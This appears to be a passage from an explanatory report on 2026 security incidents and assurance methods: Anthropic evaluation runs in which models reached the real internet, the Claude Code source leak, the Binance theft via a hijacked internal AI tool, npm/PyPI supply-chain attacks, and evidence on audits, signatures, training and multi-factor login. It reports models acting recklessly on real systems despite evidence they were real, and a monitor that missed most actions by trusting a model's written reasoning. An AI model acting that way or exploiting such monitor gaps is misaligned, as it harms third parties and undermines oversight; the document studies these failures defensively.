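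Other people could also have prevented the incidents or limited the harm. A web search could have revealed that Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. The affected organisations had weak passwords and services that required no login. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but that work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. A simulated network containing only invented companies can easily look harmless. The configuration error therefore did so much damage partly because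 Anthropic had earlier misjudged where the danger was.

Before every evaluation, outside evaluators must now verify that the test environment is sealed, and they must monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic also wants them to give models instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of assurances that there is no access. An instruction still applies even if a misconfigured network makes the assurance false.

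### The fourth incident and a revised explanation

The July review missed an incident from January 2026. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and a Claude model reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

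The narrower search, in July, depended on a correct list of which test machines could reach the internet, but Anthropic's original problem was that it didn't know which ones could. The wider search took far more resources but relied much less on anyone's beliefs about which tests had been sealed off from the internet.

The fourth incident also involved an error in Anthropic's own test software. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but a misconfiguration kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times. This fault was separate from the open network connection, so the person who left the connection open was not solely to blame.

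In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Models had continued despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now describes two failures: a configuration error that gave the models the opportunity, and reckless behaviour that its pre-release tests had not revealed.

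The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still emphasized the environment, noting that no model had decided to break out. This is compatible with Anthropic's revised account, because the models reached the internet through an open connection and then acted recklessly there. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

A staff decision also contributed to the models' behaviour. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of the models involved. One version's training included tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic released the other because employees found it much more usable, and the difference in safety test results was within the normal variation between training runs. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the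 model's unusually bad behaviour. The staff had not made a slip or broken a rule, and their decision was defensible on the evidence available at the time.

Monitoring can fail for a related reason. When Anthropic later ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the same kind of test, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, with those failures in mind.

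Critics quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* focused on the people who build the tests. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, called the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI "preventable security mistakes". Robert Costello of Merlin Group accepted that every company makes errors but expected the leading AI companies to set the standard for "designing systems that assume human error". By that standard, the lack of a second barrier behind the open connection was a more serious failure than the open connection itself.

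Most of what is known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see them. Anthropic was more critical of its models in its September account than in its July one, which counts in its favour. METR has agreed to investigate independently. That investigation is separate from METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

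### The Claude Code source leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm. Before a release, a build tool turns the source code into a compact version that computers can run but people find hard to read. The tool can also produce a source map, a file that links the compact version back to the original so that developers can trace errors during testing. Anthropic didn't intend customers to have this file.

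On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88, which contained a 59.8-megabyte source map. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download without logging in. The archive held about 513,000 lines of code in 1,906 files. A security researcher noticed within hours and Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code, which can't be revoked the way a leaked key can. According to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, other users forked one copy on GitHub thousands of times.

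Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. No attacker was involved, and the leak did not include the model's weights. But Roy Paz of the security company LayerX said the code might reveal internal interfaces and processes useful to anyone trying to get around the product's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

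VentureBeat attributes the error to a missing line in .npmignore, a file that lists what npm should leave out of a package. According to DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that the release process had a few manual steps and that the team had not done one of them correctly. The two explanations could describe the same event, but Anthropic doesn't mention .npmignore in the statements quoted in the press.

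Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic replied that nobody had. If Anthropic is right, that would clear the employee of knowingly taking a shortcut, but it would make the release process look worse, because the safeguards would have worked as designed and still let the file through.

VentureBeat's main criticism is that nobody had to review the package between the build and its publication. Earlier checks could easily miss this kind of error, because a reviewer reading source code changes does not see a file that the build tool creates later, and the program runs just as well with the extra file. The check therefore has to examine the finished package. Keys that build tools copy into web pages are hard to spot for the same reason.

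An exclusion list also makes the error more likely to go unnoticed. If a developer forgets to exclude a file, npm publishes it and everything appears to work. npm lets developers list the files to include instead. A developer who forgets to include a necessary file will probably find out quickly, because the program breaks. With an inclusion list, people would still forget files, but fewer of those mistakes would publish something private.

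VentureBeat recommends that a person review each package and that the build fail automatically if the package has an unexpected size. Cherny argued against adding more process and wanted more automation, with Claude checking the results. He seems right about this error, because a program can compare the file list with the previous release's every time, while a human reviewer might start approving releases without reading them. But an automatic check only tests for what its author anticipated, so it makes sense to include a crude one, such as a size limit, that can catch unexpected problems.

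An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic removed the software and took the code down, but evidently didn't add a check that could stop the next leak. Five days before the March leak, an error in the system that manages Anthropic's website content had exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic attributed that to human error too, according to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code source code leaked through npm registry misconfiguration*.

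The website error had little in common with the other two incidents, in which much the same packaging fault occurred twice in 13 months. It hardly matters whether the same employee made both packaging mistakes, because the weakness in the release process remained after the first leak. In James Reason's terms, that weakness was a latent condition.

### The Binance theft

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises an initial report that Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published on 3 November 2026. The attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. He worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and transfer its cryptocurrency. Binance's security team noticed and replaced his computer and the affected credentials,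 but the attackers had already learned his role and the names of colleagues.

In September the attackers posed as recruiters and approached another engineer. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the engineer was looking for a new job and had a video meeting with the supposed chief executive of an invented company. He then downloaded a coding assignment that infected his work computer. Binance's protection software did not recognise the malware, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.

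On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. They found that one machine had permission to deploy containers to the company's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that started the theft. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

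The engineer who opened the assignment misjudged it, believing the job was real. He may have knowingly taken a shortcut by using his work computer, or he may not have thought about it. His mistake explains how the attackers reached one laptop, but not how access to that laptop led to control of the wallets.

Binance also says that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of them with similar lures. If each attempt had a 1% chance of fooling somebody, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 58 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^58, or about 44%. The 1% is invented, and real attempts vary widely in quality, but a company that attracts this many attacks should expect one to succeed eventually, even if its staff are very careful.

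Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the theft "wasn't one mistake or one breach" but a campaign lasting months. The sequence of events supports him, but his description emphasizes the attackers' persistence rather than how much they could reach from an ordinary work computer. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such an enormous loss, and argued that companies should divide up their assets. As in the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers controlled several people's access.

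The hijacked AI tool was the least familiar part of the attack, since many of the attempts that Binance had blocked also used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. But attackers have long used ordinary remote-administration software in a similar way, to move from one machine to another. The difference with AI is that companies are now giving many new tools this kind of access, sometimes before anyone has worked out what an attacker could do with them.

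In an August 2026 post, METR disclosed a much milder case of stolen access, in which attackers took one of its API keys in March. The key was for using public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in this incident or another earlier in the year. Exposing a key to a public model is likely to cost some money, but an equally careless mistake that exposes an engineer with access to wallets can cost billions.

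### Blame and responsibility

The wording of an incident report can protect the company that writes it. When Anthropic called the Claude Code leak human error and "not a security breach", it made the leak sound like an isolated accident. When Teng described the theft from Binance as a "months-long campaign", he made it sound like something few companies could have resisted. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and both make the design of the company's own systems seem less important.

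A company's repairs are often good evidence of what it thinks went wrong. Binance rebuilt the affected systems, tightened its device controls and strengthened its wallet risk controls. It also decommissioned credentials linked to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Cherny's team changed its automation. Neither company presented retraining the person who made the mistake as its main remedy.

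Cherny went further and wrote that a mistake is "never an individual's fault", blaming the process, the culture or the infrastructure instead. This approach, which engineers call a blameless postmortem, is useful because staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the company then learns less from them. But "never" is too strong, because taken literally it would excuse an employee who knowingly switched off a safeguard to save time, and even an insider who did it for money.

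Blaming the process can be as uninformative as blaming a person. People design processes, and somebody at Anthropic had the authority to add a check after the first leak in February 2025. A useful report would identify the decision about that check and who can change it now, and it can do so without publishing names or punishing anyone.

In some incidents it is hard to identify an error. In May 2026, a poisoned package compromised two employees' computers at OpenAI. After an earlier attack, OpenAI had prepared settings that would have prevented the download, but it had not yet installed them on those two computers, VentureBeat reports. The employees may have done nothing unusual, and any large company needs time to update all its computers. Whether OpenAI made a mistake depends on how long the update had been under way and whether computers with access to its code were among the first to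 be updated.

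## What audits, signatures, inventories and tests can establish

Customers can't watch their suppliers handle keys or configure servers, so they rely on security assurance, which is evidence and argument that a system is as secure as its maker claims. This evidence typically includes valid signatures, component lists, auditors' reports and penetration test results. LiteLLM was already signing its container images when attackers compromised it in October, so a supplier can have such evidence and still ship malware. How much a customer should trust the evidence depends on what someone checked.

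### Signatures and build records

A digital signature uses a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a public key, which the publisher gives to everyone. To sign a file, a program computes the file's hash and processes it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and the check fails if a single byte has changed. A successful check proves that somebody who could use the private key signed exactly this file, but the customer still has to trust that the publisher kept the key safe.

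Provenance attestations extend verification from a file to how it was built. The SLSA specification grades builds by how hard these attestations are to forge. Its Build track has three levels above level zero, which has no requirements.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
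| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Against tampering during the build |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered in May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. A worm in the files then spread to other projects, including Mistral's. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attack worked. TanStack had a pull_request_target workflow that ran code from outsiders, the same kind of fault as Trivy's. The attackers used it to put malicious files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps between runs to save time. When TanStack's release workflow later restored the cache, the malicious code ran inside the genuine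 build, copied an identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages.

All the malicious packages had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch. npm's built-in provenance meets only SLSA level 2, though some reports described these attestations as level 3. The SLSA project argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked the attack, because it would not let one build contaminate another's cache. The project is defending its own standard, but the argument is sound for this route of attack. It also concedes that the faulty workflow, which could equally have leaked a stored publishing key, is outside the standard's scope.

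Both runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests detected a problem, but by then the packages were already public. An alert for any package published by a failed run would also have been a simpler check, and could have warned the maintainers within minutes.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

An attacker who controls the maintainer's account doesn't need to tamper with the build. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, which summarises CloudSEK's investigation, describes how somebody used the account of the maintainer of dforge-mcp, an MCP server for AI agents, on 9 September 2026. The attacker changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The malicious part of the release was one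 line in a 99-kilobyte file. GitHub built the package, and the registry accepted it with a valid attestation that named the attacker's commit.

The release was the latest version for about 36 minutes. It would have correctly passed npm's signature check if a customer had run it, because the package did come from that commit in that repository. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm and suspects that malware on a developer's machine gave the attacker access. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker went on to compromise any organisation.

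In June, an attacker used a stolen maintainer account to attack Red Hat's cloud packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and published from there, without touching the protected main branch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, malicious versions of 32 packages appeared within 72 seconds. npm's settings identify the permitted workflow by repository and filename and have no field for the branch, so the counterfeit workflow needed only the right filename.

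These three cases call for different checks. The table gives the likely result of each check, judging from the published accounts.

| Attack | Compare repository and branch with expected ones | Isolate builds (level 3) | Rebuild from the main branch and compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Passes | Blocks the attack | Shows a difference |
| Red Hat | Shows the wrong branch | Probably no help | Shows a difference |
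| dforge-mcp | Passes | No help | Shows no difference |

The last column depends on reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Developers often have to remove timestamps and similar details to make a build reproducible. An independent party can then rebuild a package, and a mismatch shows that something other than the source affected the original. A match does not show whether the source itself is safe, so rebuilding would not have exposed dforge-mcp.

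Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) reports that PyPI now warns users when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version, or when a project stops providing attestations. Such warnings are useful in cases like LiteLLM's mismatched build record, but an organisation that renames itself also triggers one. A missing attestation is even weaker evidence of tampering, since many older releases and projects that haven't set up the feature have none.

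Model signing applies the same idea to AI models. A model often consists of many files, so the signing tool usually computes a hash for each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A customer can then detect a swapped weight file or an added script. Like a bare hash, the signature can't reveal a backdoor already in the weights. The signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. If a volunteer quantizes a signed model to fit on a laptop, every weight file changes, and people who download the smaller version have to trust the volunteer.

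### Trusted publishing and the abandoned names

Trusted Publishing addresses a narrower problem, the theft of long-lived publishing tokens stored in build pipelines. It replaces them with short-lived tokens, which on PyPI expire within 15 minutes. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm's version used credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but less than a year later the TanStack attacker took an identity token from a build machine's memory and used it to publish.

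PyPI's *Security model and considerations* tells maintainers to treat a trusted publisher as if it were an API token, because anyone who can run the workflow can publish. At dforge-mcp, anyone who could change the code could therefore also release it. PyPI recommends building and publishing in separate jobs, so that little code has access to the token, and requiring a person to approve each run of the publishing workflow.

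PyPI also warns that when a maintainer leaves a project and the others remove her account, any trusted publisher she registered keeps working, because it belongs to the project. It may point to a repository that she still controls, and the remaining maintainers can easily forget to remove it.

The npm flaw that Bloom Security reported in October let a stranger claim a project's abandoned repository name and publish its packages. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm stopped relying on the name after the first successful release from that repository. The flaw therefore exposed only maintainers who had set up Trusted Publishing, a safer publishing method, but never used it with the repository in question, and had then renamed, moved or deleted the repository.

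A release published this way would also have carried a valid attestation. A customer who had recorded the repository's name before the change would have seen a match, because the attacker's repository had taken over that name. Comparing names therefore has the same weakness as npm's own check, and a customer could detect the new owner only by comparing the permanent number.

GitHub already knew about this type of problem. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identity its workflows present to cloud services, because a new owner of a recycled name could otherwise access the previous owner's cloud resources. Bloom reported the npm version of the weakness on 6 June, GitHub confirmed it three days later, and a fix was announced on 2 October.

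Under the fix, a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent number. Maintainers don't have to remember anything. Help Net Security notes GitHub didn't say whether the fix also covers configurations that maintainers had used before the change. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, has the same weakness.

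npm is also bringing a person back into the process. With staged publishing, the pipeline can only submit a version, and a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor authentication before anybody can install it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) adds that npm aims to stop tokens from publishing directly without that second factor in January 2027. Staging would probably have stopped all three attacks above, provided that the attacker couldn't also pass the npm login. The maintainer would have received a request to approve a release that nobody had planned.

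Maintainer approval works best for a project with few releases. A maintainer who approves several a day may approve one more without looking, and a malicious line inside an expected release would not look unusual anyway. A thief can also still use one of the new restricted tokens to change which existing version npm treats as the latest.

### Lists of components

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. On the morning when Microsoft's agent-framework was poisoned, a company with accurate lists could have searched them for versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 instead of asking every team whether it used them. Such a list can help a company find out sooner whether it is affected, but it can't prevent an attack.

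A program usually generates the software inventory, and these programs are poor. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, a 2025 literature review, found them immature and inconsistent. One study it covers found no tool that was complete and accurate across different kinds of software. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools on Python projects with known contents. One of the better tools, gh-sbom, reported the right version for 66.6% of packages, and most of the others did much worse.

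Version errors matter because flaws and poisoned releases affect particular versions. Suppose the email agent contains 100 packages, and a tool lists 90, of which 80 are really there. Its precision (the share of listed packages that are correct) is 89%, and its recall (the share of real packages that it found) is 80%. But if the tool gives the right version for only two-thirds of those 80, the company can rely on the list for about 53 of its 100 packages.

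Much of the difficulty arises because the tools read files in which developers declare their dependencies. A declaration such as "version 2 or later" doesn't show which version the installer chose. Reading a lock file or the finished product would give a better answer. The literature review also describes parser confusion, in which an attacker writes a declaration that the tool and the installer interpret differently, so that the tool leaves a component off its list.

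The best tool also depends on the task. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the output of four tools with lists researchers had made by hand for Python, Java and JavaScript projects. Microsoft's tool was the most accurate on versions in two of the three languages, but a different tool led on licences in each language. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement between tools to ambiguities in the specifications they follow.

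Even the test results are open to question, because people disagree about what counts as a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for counting only what a package manager lists. By that standard, a tool can get a perfect score while missing an old, vulnerable library whose source a developer copied in by hand, which is the component that most needs tracking.

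A bill of materials lists what's in a product, so it also usually leaves out the tools used to build it. Attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, a tool that ran in LiteLLM's pipeline but wasn't part of LiteLLM, so an ordinary bill of materials for LiteLLM would not have mentioned Trivy. It also wouldn't list a developer's laptop or the editor extensions and coding agents on it.

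Bills of materials for AI add models, datasets and sometimes training details, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for them. A program can fill in some of these fields, such as the hash of a weight file. Somebody has to write down the information about training data, and a company that uses a commercial model over the internet can only copy what the provider discloses. An empty dataset field may mean that the provider kept the data secret or that nobody asked about it.

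### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

Corporate customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls, meaning the rules and routines that protect its systems and data. The examination always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

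The supplier describes its own system and controls, and the auditor tests that description. If the supplier requires staff to revoke leaked keys within a day, the auditor can ask for a list of leaked keys and check some of them. If 40 keys leaked during the period, staff forgot to revoke one, and the auditor samples five, the chance of picking the forgotten key is 12.5%. If that key belongs to an experimental platform that the supplier left out of the description, the chance is zero. A clean report is decent evidence that the routines exist and that people usually follow them, but a single exception can be enough for an attacker, as it was at LiteLLM in October.

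All this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous article accused Delve, a start-up that sells AI-powered help with certification, of fabricating evidence of security controls, producing identical audit reports and sending certifications to unaccredited firms overseas. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain similar wording, since many reports describe the same controls, but they would not explain fabricated evidence, if there was any. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, treats the allegations as unresolved.

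LiteLLM was a Delve customer but left after the March compromise, as TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* reports. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and look for independent auditors. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. LiteLLM has since announced that its updated SOC 2 report is available.

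The allegations concern Delve's practices in general and don't show that LiteLLM, one of its customers, received a false report. Even an honest auditor might have missed the problem, because running a vulnerability scanner before each release would probably have counted in LiteLLM's favour. The March compromise therefore shouldn't be blamed on a bad certificate.

Mondaq advises customers to read audit reports instead of just collecting them. A customer should check whether the report covers the service it buys, when the testing took place, what has changed since and who did the audit. The commentary also suggests being curious when an auditor reports no incidents across dozens of organisations. A small customer with 50 suppliers will struggle to do this for each one, which helps explain why so many people settle for keeping the report on file.

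### Penetration tests and red teams

Auditors mostly examine records, whereas penetration testers attack the system. The testers agree with the customer on which systems they may attack, by what means and for how long, typically a week or two. They then list the weaknesses they found, often with a demonstration of each. In a red-team exercise, the attackers are instead given a goal, such as reaching the customer database, and may use any agreed route, which can include deceiving staff. The exercise also tests whether the defenders notice the attack. It covers fewer weaknesses than a penetration test because a team that finds one way in has little reason to look for others.

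A successful attack is strong evidence, since it proves that at least one route is open. Finding nothing is much weaker. Suppose that a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its system has a serious hole, and that the testers would find such a hole 60% of the time. They find nothing. The chance that there is a hole is now

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The clean test result has cut the company's estimate of the chance of a serious hole by almost half, which may well be worth the fee. But nearly three in ten companies in this position would still have one. A clean result also shouldn't change the estimate for any system the testers weren't allowed to touch.

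Human error weakens these tests mainly through their scope, because people who forget about a system also leave it off the list of systems to test. A test confined to LiteLLM's main product in the summer of 2026 would not have covered the experimental agent platform whose master key was still valid.

Attackers also have more time than testers. The attackers of Binance took about four months, whereas testers who have ten working days will sensibly concentrate on the most likely routes. Test results go out of date. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the same week that attackers published the malicious release, so a test in September would have examined a stricter process than the one in use that week. Testers can't use every method that criminals can. Few companies would let a red team offer engineers fake jobs and infect their computers, which is how the attackers reached Binance.

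AI agents are harder to test because the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. If a malicious email takes over an email agent on 1% of attempts, a tester who sends it 100 times still has a 37% chance of seeing no success (0.99^100). The attack must fail about 300 times in a row before the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the result applies only to that email and that version of the agent, so it may not hold if a criminal writes a different email or the model's provider changes the model.

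### What the law and official guidance require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, which recommends that developers protect their build environments, keep provenance data for the components of each release (for example in a bill of materials) and test their software for flaws. A 2024 supplement for generative AI adds advice on protecting model weights and checking training data before use. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding through a contract.

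The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to hardware and software products that companies sell in the EU or supply there for free as part of a business. It normally covers a commercial software kit that customers install, but not an internal tool like the email agent. From 11 December 2027, when most of the duties begin, manufacturers will have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly and provide security updates throughout a support period.

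Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, which would normally include a poisoned release. These duties should produce better records than voluntary blog posts do, although the authorities need not publish the reports.

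The Act also requires a bill of materials, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. Going by Cesarano and Monperrus's count, a list that met only this minimum could leave out about 59% of the packages in AI projects. For most types of product, the Act lets manufacturers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

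## Trials and field data on safeguards against human error

An auditor can confirm that a company trains its staff or requires a second login step, but not that either measure prevents break-ins. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who have the safeguard with similar people who don't, most reliably in a randomised trial. Such trials are rare in security, but one of the largest examined staff training.

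### Phishing training at a health system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system, through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get people to click a link or type in a password. Each employee received one simulated email a month, and anyone who clicked its link failed the test. The health system had randomly divided its staff into five groups. Employees in four groups who clicked the link saw a training page, with a different style of training for each group. Those in the control group saw an error message.

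On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Staff also had to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

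One reason is that few people used the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more conscientious, although people who completed a non-interactive page showed no such improvement. The trial shows that training as companies commonly deliver it does little, but a good course that people finished might do more.

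In a 12-month company study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), researchers measured a baseline before any training and then sent employees a different email each time. Without a control group, a fall in the click rate would be hard to interpret, because the later emails may just have been less convincing.

An improvement of 1.7 percentage points matters even less when the attacker needs only one click. If an attacker emails 20 untrained engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Training that lowers each engineer's chance to 8.3% reduces the overall chance only to 82%.

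### A second login step

Training is meant to make mistakes rarer, while multi-factor login limits the damage from a mistake by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. A thief who tricks an employee into giving away her password still needs her phone or another device to log in.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much multi-factor authentication protects Microsoft business accounts. Specialists examined accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers, who work at Microsoft, extrapolated the results to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

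Organisations chose whether to use multi-factor login, so those that did may have been more careful in other ways too. Meyer and colleagues reduce this problem in a second analysis, which covers 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login where an attacker had the leaked password and tried to use it. The second login step stopped 98.6% of these attacks. The owners' general carefulness can't explain much of that, because the passwords had already leaked.

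The two studies allow a rough comparison. Suppose 100 employees of a company would give their passwords to an attacker. Training as effective as Ho and colleagues measured would reduce that number to 83. With multi-factor login, all 100 would still lose their passwords, but at Microsoft's rate the attacker would get into only one or two accounts. Determined attackers succeed more often. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped only 76% of targeted attacks. Even at that rate, the attacker would get into only 24 accounts. The comparison favors training, because not everyone who clicks a link goes on to type in a password.

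A known weakness of codes is that a fake login page can ask for the code too and pass it on immediately. A hardware security key is a small device that responds only to the website it was registered with, so a fake page gets nothing useful from it even if the employee is fooled. Meyer and colleagues report failure rates of 1.66% for codes sent by text message and about 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app, but they give no rate for hardware keys, so the expectation that keys do better rests on how they work rather than on these data.

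### Stolen tokens and stolen accounts

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the beginning of 2024. In March 2026 attackers still published malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, because they had a publishing token, which let them upload without logging in and so without a second factor.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm or PyPI packages. The attacks included 41 malicious releases. He then worked out which releases different registry rules would have stopped. If the registries had refused all uploads made with a token, they would have stopped 20. The other 21 came from maintainers' accounts that the attackers had taken over.

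Refusing tokens seems to cause little disruption once a project has a replacement. Santos-Grueiro looked at 26 packages on crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, that had adopted one such replacement, trusted publishing. Only three of their 519 later releases used a token.

To limit the harm from stolen accounts, npm has since June 2026 blocked changes to high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or logs in with a recovery code, according to GitHub. This might have stopped the March 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript package, because the attacker had changed the email address on the maintainer's account, and the maintainer would have had three days to notice. However, an attacker who knows the rule can avoid that trigger by not changing the address.

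### Waiting before installing

Another rule depends only on a release's age, not on how it was published. A company sets its installer to skip any version that is less than, say, three days old. If the registry removes a malicious version within those three days, the company never installs it.

The malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's collection stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A company that fetches the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have about a 13% chance (3.1 / 24) of downloading a malicious release that was online for that long. A build pipeline that fetches the newest version every hour would be almost certain to download it. Waiting before installing new releases is therefore more valuable when automatic builds are frequent.

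| Rule | Malicious releases stopped, of 41 |
|---|---|
| Refuse releases with a weaker build record than earlier ones | 17 |
| Refuse uploads made with a token | 20 |
| Wait one day | 36 |
| Wait three days | 40 |
| Wait seven days | 40 |

Santos-Grueiro gives the results for waits of one and seven days. The three-day result follows from his removal times, since every release with a known removal time was removed within two and a half days. On this evidence, waiting a week gains a company nothing over waiting three days.

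The first rule in the table is an optional setting in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. It stops fewer attacks than a delay, but it would have caught all five releases that stayed available for more than a day. It also blocked legitimate updates to the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those 16 were blocked because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Santos-Grueiro adds that the attackers could have passed the check for 15 of the 17 releases by supplying a build record.

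Waiting before installing new releases would have helped many LiteLLM users in March. According to PyPI's incident report on the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, the malicious LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads before their removal. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of a delay, because an undiscovered backdoor has no removal date. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against malicious code that lies dormant or maintainers who sabotage their own projects. In an earlier set of ten attacks, chosen for their prominence by the engineer William Woodruff, a seven-day delay would have stopped eight, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

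#### Late fixes and reliance on others

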